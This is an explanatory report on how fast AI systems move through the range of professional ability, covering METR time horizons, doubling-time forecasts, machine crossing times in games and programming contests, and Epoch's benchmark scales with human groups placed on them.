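# How fast AI moves through the range of professional ability, and how much long tasks should count in forecasts

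## What it means for AI to match professionals

Forecasters often try to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will match human professionals, meaning that an AI does the work of a programmer, a lawyer or a research scientist as well as the person does. The date matters for employment and for the income of AI companies. It also matters for the speed of AI progress, because the people who build AI systems are professionals too. Published dates differ widely, partly because forecasters mean different things by "match".

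The share of a professional's work that an AI can do depends on whether we count tasks or hours. Suppose a software engineer works 167 hours in a month. She fixes 40 small faults in her company's accounting program, at about an hour each, and spends the other 127 hours on one project, moving all the customer records to a new database. If an AI system can do the fixes but not the project, it can do 40 of her 41 tasks, or 98%, but those tasks take up only 24% of her hours. Two forecasters who agree on what the AI can do could therefore disagree about whether it has nearly matched her or still has a long way to go.

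What they have to settle is whom to compare the AI with, which tasks to count, and how often the AI must succeed.

### People, tasks and success rates

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as 500 programming exercises that a computer marks by running the code. A score of 70% means little on its own, so researchers give the same tasks to people. The human baseline is the score or time that a stated group of people achieved on those tasks. It depends on who is in the group. Ten newly qualified accountants and ten senior tax partners will set quite different baselines on the same tax questions. The professional range is the span of performance from an ordinary competent professional to the best professionals in a field. If ordinary tax accountants score 60% and the best score 85%, the range is 25 points wide, and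 an AI that gains ten points a year crosses it in two and a half years.

In the engineer's case, the AI could be compared with an average programmer, a colleague who knows this database well, one of the best database engineers anywhere, or the whole team she works in. When tasks are measured by how long they take people, a stronger human baseline makes the same AI achievement count as a shorter task. A fault that takes a freelancer five hours may take the colleague who wrote the code thirty minutes, so an AI that repairs it has done a five-hour task or a half-hour task, depending on whose time is used.

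The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times contractors with about five years' experience on average, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR (2026) acknowledges in an essay on the method's limits that top engineers would be faster. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is much harsher, calling the sample of people tiny and biased and the tasks contrived.

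Task length is how long a task takes a suitably skilled person, not how long it takes the AI, which is usually much less. A group of independent short tasks doesn't count as one long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour. By the same rule, the engineer's 40 fixes are 40 one-hour tasks. The database project counts as one long task because each step depends on what went wrong in the steps before it.

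*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to estimate it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

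The success rate also matters. If the AI succeeds on half of the 40 fixes, twenty are wrong and the engineer has to find out which. At 98%, fewer than one is wrong on average. METR notes that some work is worth handing over only at a rate that high, particularly where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus calls 50% a low bar for this reason, and adds that a software engineer's real job may involve overseeing projects that last months or years. Both criticisms seem fair as objections to what people read into METR's time horizons. They matter less when the horizons are used to track change, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

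### Exams and jobs

AI systems have beaten experts on many benchmarks without taking over the experts' jobs. GDPval, a benchmark from the AI company OpenAI, was a serious attempt to bring benchmarks closer to real work. Hundreds of experts helped build its realistic tasks, which came from a wide range of occupations. By early 2026 the model GPT-5.2 had matched those experts, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The researcher then gave leading AI agents three tasks from his own job, and none of the agents produced work he could use.

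Before a benchmark begins, somebody has already done part of the job by choosing the problem, gathering the materials and deciding what counts as a right answer. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks connect to other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the work was any good. These features are hard to include in a test that a computer can mark.

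Partial success also counts for less at work than in an exam. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, marked AI output against the standards that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The best models met 65% of those standards, which would be a respectable exam result, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the output for every task if a person had submitted it.

The tasks that make up a job change as AI improves. Epoch AI gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If an AI becomes better than the staff at writing questions in advance, asking good follow-ups during the recording becomes the scarce skill, and the staff put their effort into that. A forecaster who treats a job as a fixed list of tasks, and predicts that it will end when AI can do them all, will probably pick too early a date. But AI does take over some tasks. Hong and her co-authors dropped basic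 chart-making from their test because one model now makes an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

AI can also change a job a great deal before it matches the person who does it. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, so 1 means no speed-up. Suppose the engineer now spends half an hour on each one-hour fix, ten minutes instructing the AI and twenty checking its code. Her uplift on fixes is 2, but her month's work falls from 167 hours to 147, so her uplift on the whole job is about 1.14. Uplift can't be calculated from a time horizon. As METR explains, one would need records of how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

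Automated AI research means AI developing better AI with little or no human labour. The AI would propose a new training method, write the code, run the experiment, interpret the result and choose what to try next. Forecasters pay special attention to this milestone because it could speed up all later progress. Some place an earlier milestone before it, the Automated Coder, which is AI so useful for coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from the later milestone of AI that can do all digital tasks, and warns that people who talk about "timelines" are often talking about different events.

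### AI ability in late 2026

GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete software tasks that took people about three hours. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

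AI ability remains very uneven across tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

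The ranking of models depends on the subject. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single capability score, fitted from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on it and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Jaeho Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now top the index, but neither met Epoch's employee standard when Kelly Hong tested them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

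METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to AI models. Outsiders can't check this figure because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### From a level and a rate to a date

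Most forecasts of when AI will match professionals, however elaborate, contain the same short chain: a present level, a rate of progress, a required level, and the date that follows from them. When the level is a time horizon, the rate is usually a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A doubling time of six months multiplies the horizon by four in a year; three months multiplies it by sixteen. If $L$ is the present level, $R$ the required level and $D$ the doubling time, the wait is

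$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{R}{L}\right)$$

In February 2026 Epoch AI used this reasoning to project that a horizon of about six hours, doubling twice a year, would reach about 24 hours of labour, or three working days, by December. In April Timothy Lee, assuming a doubling every six or seven months, expected AI to complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long tasks in 2028. AI completed week-long tasks slightly earlier than he expected.

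The required level here is the engineer's month, a horizon of 167 working hours, which METR's original trend projected for 2030. The dates below start from late November 2026 and use two present levels. One is the working week on METR's tasks. The other comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which estimates the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time on real work given to it by staff inside AI companies. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the AI's favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

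| Present level | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | 3.6 months | 2.1 | July 2027 |
| 40 hours (METR's tasks) | 7 months | 2.1 | February 2028 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success) | 3.6 months | 9.3 | September 2029 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success) | 7 months | 9.3 | April 2032 |

These are calculations rather than predictions, and the lower two rows may well be too early, since Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's own tasks has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Still, they show which disagreements affect the forecast most. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of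 the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate, whereas changing the tasks and the success rate adds more than seven doublings.

The calculations also assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before (superexponential growth), every date in the table would be earlier.

The required level is the hardest part to defend, because a month-long horizon might not mean that AI had matched the engineer. METR raises the same doubt about a three-year horizon, which might describe an AI that can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one that can do the job with no help at all. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a human, so they can't show which description is right. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI takes over, because the remaining failures tend to be more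 complicated and take people longer to fix.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the calculation. Timed tasks measure both AI's level of ability and its rate of improvement, and statistical reanalyses show how far to trust each measurement. Long projects and paid work test whether that level holds outside the benchmark, and they offer the best hints about what level is required. Forecasting models must include an explicit required level. Measurements of coding uplift and of AI companies' revenue help show whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement. Old predictions whose dates have passed allow a check on the whole calculation. Human scores on benchmark scales give the width of the professional range, as do records of games and other contests in which machines have already crossed it. Those records also show how many years the crossing took.

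## How long machines have taken to pass from ordinary to top human performance

People argued about how quickly AI would pass from ordinary to exceptional human ability long before it could do much professional work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, drew intelligence as a line with a mouse far to one side and the village idiot and Einstein almost together. He reasoned that all human brains share one design and that the differences between them are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. Some people inferred that soon after developers built an AI as capable as the dullest person, they should be able to build one as capable as the cleverest, so AI would be a mediocre employee only briefly before it outperformed everyone.

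Katja Grace rejects this line of reasoning in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *The range of human intelligence*, also from AI Impacts, gives the theoretical part of the argument against it. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only slowly, so people carry different numbers of them. If some of these mutations impair thinking, people will differ in ability however hard it is to improve on the brain's basic design. Similarly, removing a random part can ruin a car, but building a fast car is still hard. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence of how much work lies between a mediocre AI and an excellent one.

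Direct measurements of human variation don't settle the question either. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones. A contributor to *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* cites 1935 work by the psychologist David Wechsler, which found that when an ability has an absolute scale, the best and worst of a thousand people often differ only by a factor of two or three. Both findings could be true, since small differences in basic ability may add up to large differences in output. But neither measures how many years machines take to cross the human range.

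Grace's more useful reply was to look at tasks on which machines had already overtaken people and measure how long they took to go from ordinary to top human performance. Scott Alexander found her data very convincing, but he also found Yudkowsky's argument compelling, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) he looked for theories that would reconcile the two. Yudkowsky has since agreed that he underestimated how long machines would take.

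### Crossing times in games and image recognition

Grace reported in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (2015) that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, and backgammon programs took about two. AI Impacts later worked out dates for more tasks.

| Task | Lower human level | Upper human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: plays like a beginner | 2006: has a higher rating than any human ever | 49 |
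| Draughts | about 1956: beats novices | 1994: draws with the world champion | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987: better than beginners | 2017: better than the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998: beats a new player | December 2018: beats a strong professional | about 21 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012: better than untrained people | 2015: better than one practised person | 3 |

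The early dates are uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first chess rating comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. Part of the evidence in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* is a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points when shareholders saw a draughts program play. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. However, an error of five years makes little difference to a total of 49 years.

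Inconsistent standards for top human performance are a bigger problem. Chess has the strictest standard. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts counts the crossing as complete only in 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, above the highest human rating of 2882. In Go, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in three games in May 2017, but that doesn't prove it was the better player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore uses a version from that October, which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. The October version would have been better than Ke Jie even if the May version could beat him in only about one game in eight.

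The draughts program Chinook never defeated Marion Tinsley, the champion. It drew six games with him and took the title when he withdrew because of cancer. The StarCraft figure is the weakest. AlphaStar beat a player who finished 13th in that year's professional circuit, which doesn't show that it was the best in the world. The early date is also for the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II.

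ImageNet is the only fast case in the table, and its human levels are unlike the others. The task is to name the category of each photograph in a large collection, with five guesses per photograph. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) bases the lower level on five people who tried the task and got a median of 81% right. It bases the upper level on one person who had practised on the categories and got 5.1% wrong. Nobody classifies ImageNet pictures for a living, so nobody knows what a gifted and fully trained person would score. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by the same question, treats the same 5.1% error rate as average human performance. On that reading, machines became superhuman in 2017, when their error rate fell to half the human one.

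These tasks are also an odd sample. The index in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists crossing times for only five tasks, and four of them are games. Researchers can study games because players keep ratings and hold championships. But a reader of Grace's 2015 article pointed out that people may prefer to compete at things that reward practice, and a chess beginner differs from a grandmaster mostly in training. Much of the 49 years may therefore reflect the effect of practice. Forecasts about professional work require the time taken for the later part of the crossing, where everybody has already trained.

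Chess ratings allow a rough estimate of how long programs took to move through each part of the human range. The Elo system turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score. AI Impacts puts a beginner at 800, an average player at 1500 and a professional at 2200. The highest-rated human is 682 points above that professional, a gap almost as large as the one between average and professional. At that distance, the professional should expect to score about 2% of the points against the top player. Programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. If the gains had been steady, programs would have taken about 33 years to get from beginner to professional and another 16 to pass the best human.

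### Programming and mathematics contests

Programming contests provide newer evidence. In September 2024, OpenAI published scores from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. According to figures quoted by the Codeforces user sberens, GPT-4o reached the 11th percentile of human competitors, and a later model tuned for contests beat 93% of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. OpenAI's models also solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, the university championship, including one that no human team solved.

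The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan are a harder test because they bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers. Competitors in the heuristic division look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem, while those in the algorithm division must compute exact answers efficiently. In 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the heuristic division after ten hours of work. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5% more, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

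A year later OpenAI won both divisions. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its heuristic score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that six months earlier its systems couldn't have solved most of the problems.

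Other developers made similar progress in ordinary AtCoder contests, which are open to far more people. An agent described in Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* finished 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025. In a later contest, a Sakana AI agent beat all 804 human participants, using $1,300 of computing.

The date when machines pass the best humans depends heavily on which humans they are compared with. In 2025 OpenAI's systems could outscore every university team at ICPC, but they were too weak for AtCoder's algorithm final. A forecaster who treated the university champions as the best humans would have put that date a year too early.

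The International Mathematical Olympiad, another contest for school students, is also limited as a measure because its maximum score is 42 points. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard, which roughly the top tenth of contestants meet. A handful of students get full marks in most years. An AI with full marks would only tie with them, and the Olympiad couldn't measure how much better it might be.

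### Progress in standard deviations

Percentiles are awkward for measuring speed because they bunch up at the top. Moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile takes a tiny improvement, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes a considerable one. Some researchers therefore convert percentiles to standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, somebody one SD above average beats about 84% of people and somebody two SDs above beats about 98%. For a percentile $p$, written as a fraction, the position in SDs is

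$$z = \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. For the informatics Olympiad, $\Phi^{-1}(0.49)$ is about −0.03 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is about 2.05. OpenAI's system therefore gained about 2.1 SDs in a year.

Progress has been slower in virology. One benchmark measures the share of expert virologists that each model beats. GPT-4 Turbo, released in June 2023, was at the 43rd percentile (0.18 SDs below the average expert), and o3, released in April 2025, was at the 94th (1.55 SDs above). A line fitted to these two models and four in between rises by about 0.90 SDs a year. The person who fitted the line extended it to predict an AI six SDs above the average expert by around 2030. Only about one person in a billion would be that good, so there is no human score to check the prediction against.

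Progress in chess was far slower. Grace roughly estimates one standard deviation (SD) of chess skill at 300 Elo points, and programs gained 43 points a year, or about 0.14 SDs. These comparisons are loose because the size of an SD depends on the group being measured. Contestants at the informatics Olympiad are the best school programmers in their countries, so two SDs among them may be a smaller improvement than two SDs among programmers in general.

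Measuring progress by calendar time also leaves out how much developers spend. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, June 2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead measures it against effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He estimates that a tenfold increase yields a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations in ability within a profession, three times as many copies of the AI, and a 1.25-fold increase in its speed.

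Greenblatt's main evidence is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams with known human scores. With perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute, GPT-4 scored 0.5 SDs higher on the SAT, 1.2 higher on the law school admission test and 1.9 higher on AP calculus. Successive OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one SD each on Codeforces problems. Greenblatt acknowledges "huge error bars", and the uncertainty is warranted because the relationship between brain size and IQ in humans would imply two to six SDs per tenfold increase. He estimates that effective compute grows around 15-fold a year, or 1.2 tenfold increases. Multiplying this by his estimate of SDs per tenfold increase gives about 1.4 SDs a year, which is between the virology and Olympiad rates.

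### From decent professionals to the best

Greenblatt suspects that his SD model predicts overly fast progress near the top of the human range, because machines have historically taken longer to get through it. In one example, he supposes that AI takes two years to go from the level of the median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers. A testable version of this view is that AI often needs over a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating every professional.

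Greenblatt's figures can be used to predict how long AI will take to go from the level of a decent professional to that of the best. Suppose a profession has two million members and a decent professional ranks 200,000th, at the bottom of the top tenth. The best member is about 3.6 SDs higher. At 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase in effective compute, AI needs three such increases, which would take about two and a half years at the present rate of growth. Greenblatt also offers a model in which each tenfold increase improves the AI's rank by a factor of 20, which gives about 3.4 years. He thinks this model may be more accurate around the level of top humans. Even going from the 1,000th-best professional to the best would take 1.1 years under the first model and 1.9 under the second.

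The historical record mostly agrees, as far as anyone can find suitable starting points.

| Task | Beats or matches good players | Beats or matches the best | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | 1962: beats a future state champion | 1994: draws with the world champion | 32 |
| Chess on commercial hardware | 1997: plays at roughly 2400–2500 | 2006: passes the highest human rating | 9 |
| Limit poker | 2007: Polaris, which beat a team of six professionals | 2015: Cepheus, which is unbeatable | 8 |
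| Jeopardy!, a television quiz | lower champion level | 2011: beats Ken Jennings | 2–3 |
| No-limit poker, two players | 2015: statistical tie with professionals | 2017: beats four professionals by a wide margin | 2 |
| Go | October 2015: beats the European champion | May 2017: beats the top-ranked player | 1.6 |
| Algorithm contests | September 2024: beats 93% on Codeforces | 2026: beats all AtCoder finalists | under 2 |
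| Heuristic contests | May 2025: 21st of over 1,000 | 2026: beats all AtCoder finalists | just over 1 |

All of these took more than a year, which is consistent with the claim, but their starting points differ widely. Most Codeforces competitors aren't professionals, and coming 21st out of 1,000 is much better than decent. A stricter definition of the starting level could bring the heuristic case under a year. Still, forecasts for matching the best professionals should probably be at least a year later than forecasts for matching decent ones.

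The crossing times have also become much shorter, and growing investment is a likely reason. Grace's 2015 figures imply that chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Hardware alone would therefore have needed 11 to 23 doublings to take a program from 2200 to the best human rating, or roughly 23 to 45 years at one doubling every two years. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it doubles nearly four times a year, and the same number of doublings takes three to six years. This is only an illustration, because effective compute includes better algorithms as well as hardware, but it suggests that the old crossing times are poor guides to the next one.

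Future AI might also get more from each doubling than chess programs did. Grace raised this possibility, calculating very roughly that a human brain gains about 300 Elo points when it doubles in size. A single system can also cross the human range quickly once somebody has found the right method. By Greenblatt's reading of its published results, AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human Go player to above the best between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run. Go programmers had worked for decades before such a run was possible. If AI research works the same way, AI systems could be mediocre researchers for a long time and then improve abruptly, and we couldn't have predicted this from the table.

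Contests leave out much of what professionals do. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the longest problem here lasted two days. The organisers had already defined its goal and scoring rule. Epoch AI observed that AI's economic effects remained muted even after it had matched experts on GDPval's more realistic tasks. Greenblatt has been impressed by how well AI does large programming tasks that are easy to check, but he wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that, at the current rate, AI seemed at least several years away from matching top experts' research taste.

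## Placing groups of people on AI benchmark scales

Games and contests provide human records for a few unusual skills. Benchmarks cover far more subjects, but each is informative only for a short time, because models all score 0% when they are too weak for it and close to 100% once they are good enough. Most recent benchmarks have gone from too hard to too easy within a year or two, which may be less time than AI takes to get from the level of ordinary professionals to that of the best. Researchers have tried to solve this by combining many benchmarks into one long scale and marking where groups of people would fall on it.

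### From many benchmarks to one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They gave each model one number for its ability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, much as chess puzzles can have ratings as well as chess players. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

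$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve. It is nearly flat at 0% when the benchmark is much too hard for the model, climbs when ability and difficulty are close, and flattens again near 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

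The researchers collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, but the method can still compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B were tested on an easy benchmark, and B and C on a hard one, the method can use B's scores to compare A with C.

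Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Models' ability scores correlated strongly with METR's time horizons.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the continuously updated version. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same curve but different units, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A worked example in Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

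| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula also works backwards, from a benchmark score to an ECI. A model that gets 72% on ARC-AGI should have an ECI of about 150, and should therefore get about 59% on WeirdML, even if nobody has tested it there. We could place a group of people in the same way. But the result is reliable only when the score is near the middle of the range. Going from 50% to 51% on ARC-AGI raises the implied ECI by 0.2 points, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 3.3. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 3.3 points is nearly three months of AI progress.

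A single score also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress. These scores compare the model only with other models. We would need to place people on the scale too to learn whether the model is closer to professional mathematicians than to professional programmers.

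### People entered as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to an AI benchmark scale in March 2026. The lab collected published human scores on the benchmarks, sorted them into groups, and entered each group into the calculation as if it were another model.

Average humans are mostly crowd workers, whom researchers pay to do small tasks online. Skilled generalists are educated people outside their own subject, such as a physicist answering chemistry questions. Domain experts usually have a PhD in the subject or are studying for one. A committee of experts combines several people's results, and top performers are exceptional individuals.

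| Group | Ability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not yet (GPT-5, the best model in the data, scored 2.81) |
| Top performer | 4.53 | forecast for October 2027 |

The lab made the forecast by extending a straight-line trend in the leading models' abilities, with a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, matched the domain experts. On these figures, AI would take about two and a half years to go from an expert's level to a top performer's, which happens to equal one of Greenblatt's estimates for going from a decent professional to the best.

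The agreement is probably luck, because the top-performer level depends on only two scores. A top player scored 90% on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The medallist's score covered problems of all difficulty levels, but the lab entered it for the hardest level alone. In a later version, the lab moved the medallist down to the domain-expert level. The ten-month interval looks much too narrow for a target based on so little data.

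The committee level isn't much better supported. It also depends on two numbers, and one of them, 80% on a finance benchmark, is how often experts agreed with one another, not a test score.

### When easy questions look hard

The table puts the groups in a sensible order partly because the lab left out eight of the 38 benchmarks. When it included all 38, the average human came out as more capable than the skilled generalists and the domain experts.

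The method estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how badly AI models do on it. Common-sense questions and simple physics puzzles in pictures were historically hard for AI, so the method treated them as hard. These were the tests that researchers had mostly given to ordinary people, who found them easy. Three volunteers got everything right on VPCT, a test of such physics puzzles.

Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult science exams. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, people with or studying for PhDs in other subjects scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The average human therefore had excellent scores on apparently hard tests, while the skilled generalist had some very low scores.

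The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried filling the gaps by estimating how each group would have scored on the tests it hadn't taken. This moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human still ranked too high. The lab thinks the remaining error probably comes from missing data. More data would help, but no single order of difficulty would suit both people and AI. People who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost always answer a question about everyday events, whereas AI models have often solved the chemistry problem and failed the everyday question. The October 2027 forecast therefore applies only to technical and scientific tests, which the lab kept because their order of difficulty is roughly the same for people and AI.

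### Four abilities instead of one

In late August 2026 the lab wrote up a new version that gives every model and every group of people four abilities. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, as a school exam might depend mostly on algebra and slightly on reading. The expected score is

$$g_b + (1-g_b)\,\sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\right)$$

where $\theta_{mk}$ is the test-taker's level on ability $k$, $a_{bk}$ is the weight, $d_b$ is the difficulty and $g_b$ is the score that somebody would get by guessing.

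In this formula, a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of its abilities at once, but unfortunately the calculation did not converge. Many jobs are probably more like that version. For example, an accountant's knowledge of the whole tax code doesn't make up for being unable to finish a set of accounts.

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. Many different sets of abilities fit such thin data equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave conflicting answers. The lab therefore added two assumptions, which statisticians call priors:

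- A domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every ability, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members. This is a strict rule that the data can't overturn.
- Each new release in a family of models, such as Claude Opus, probably improves on the one before. The data can overturn this.

With both assumptions, all the runs found the same four abilities, and the model predicted scores that the lab had held back much better than a single scale did. However, the lab now assumes the sensible ranking of people rather than finding it. On its own, this assumption didn't improve the predictions.

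| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models in late August 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, and WMDP (hazardous biology and chemistry) | above every human group | already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | about level with skilled generalists | pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
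| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average humans, below experts | reach experts by spring 2027 and pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old tests | unknown, as nobody has run recent models on the main tests | none |

Models lead the human groups by a wide margin in science. The best model scored 81% on the chemistry part of WMDP, while domain experts scored 43%. Every model since 2023 ranks above the human groups on this ability, although nobody would have hired a 2023 model as a chemist. In the lab's earlier version, models caught up with domain experts only in 2025. The lab accepts that these benchmarks mostly test recall of facts from across a whole field, which no single chemist can match, and are a weaker measure of the ability to do science.

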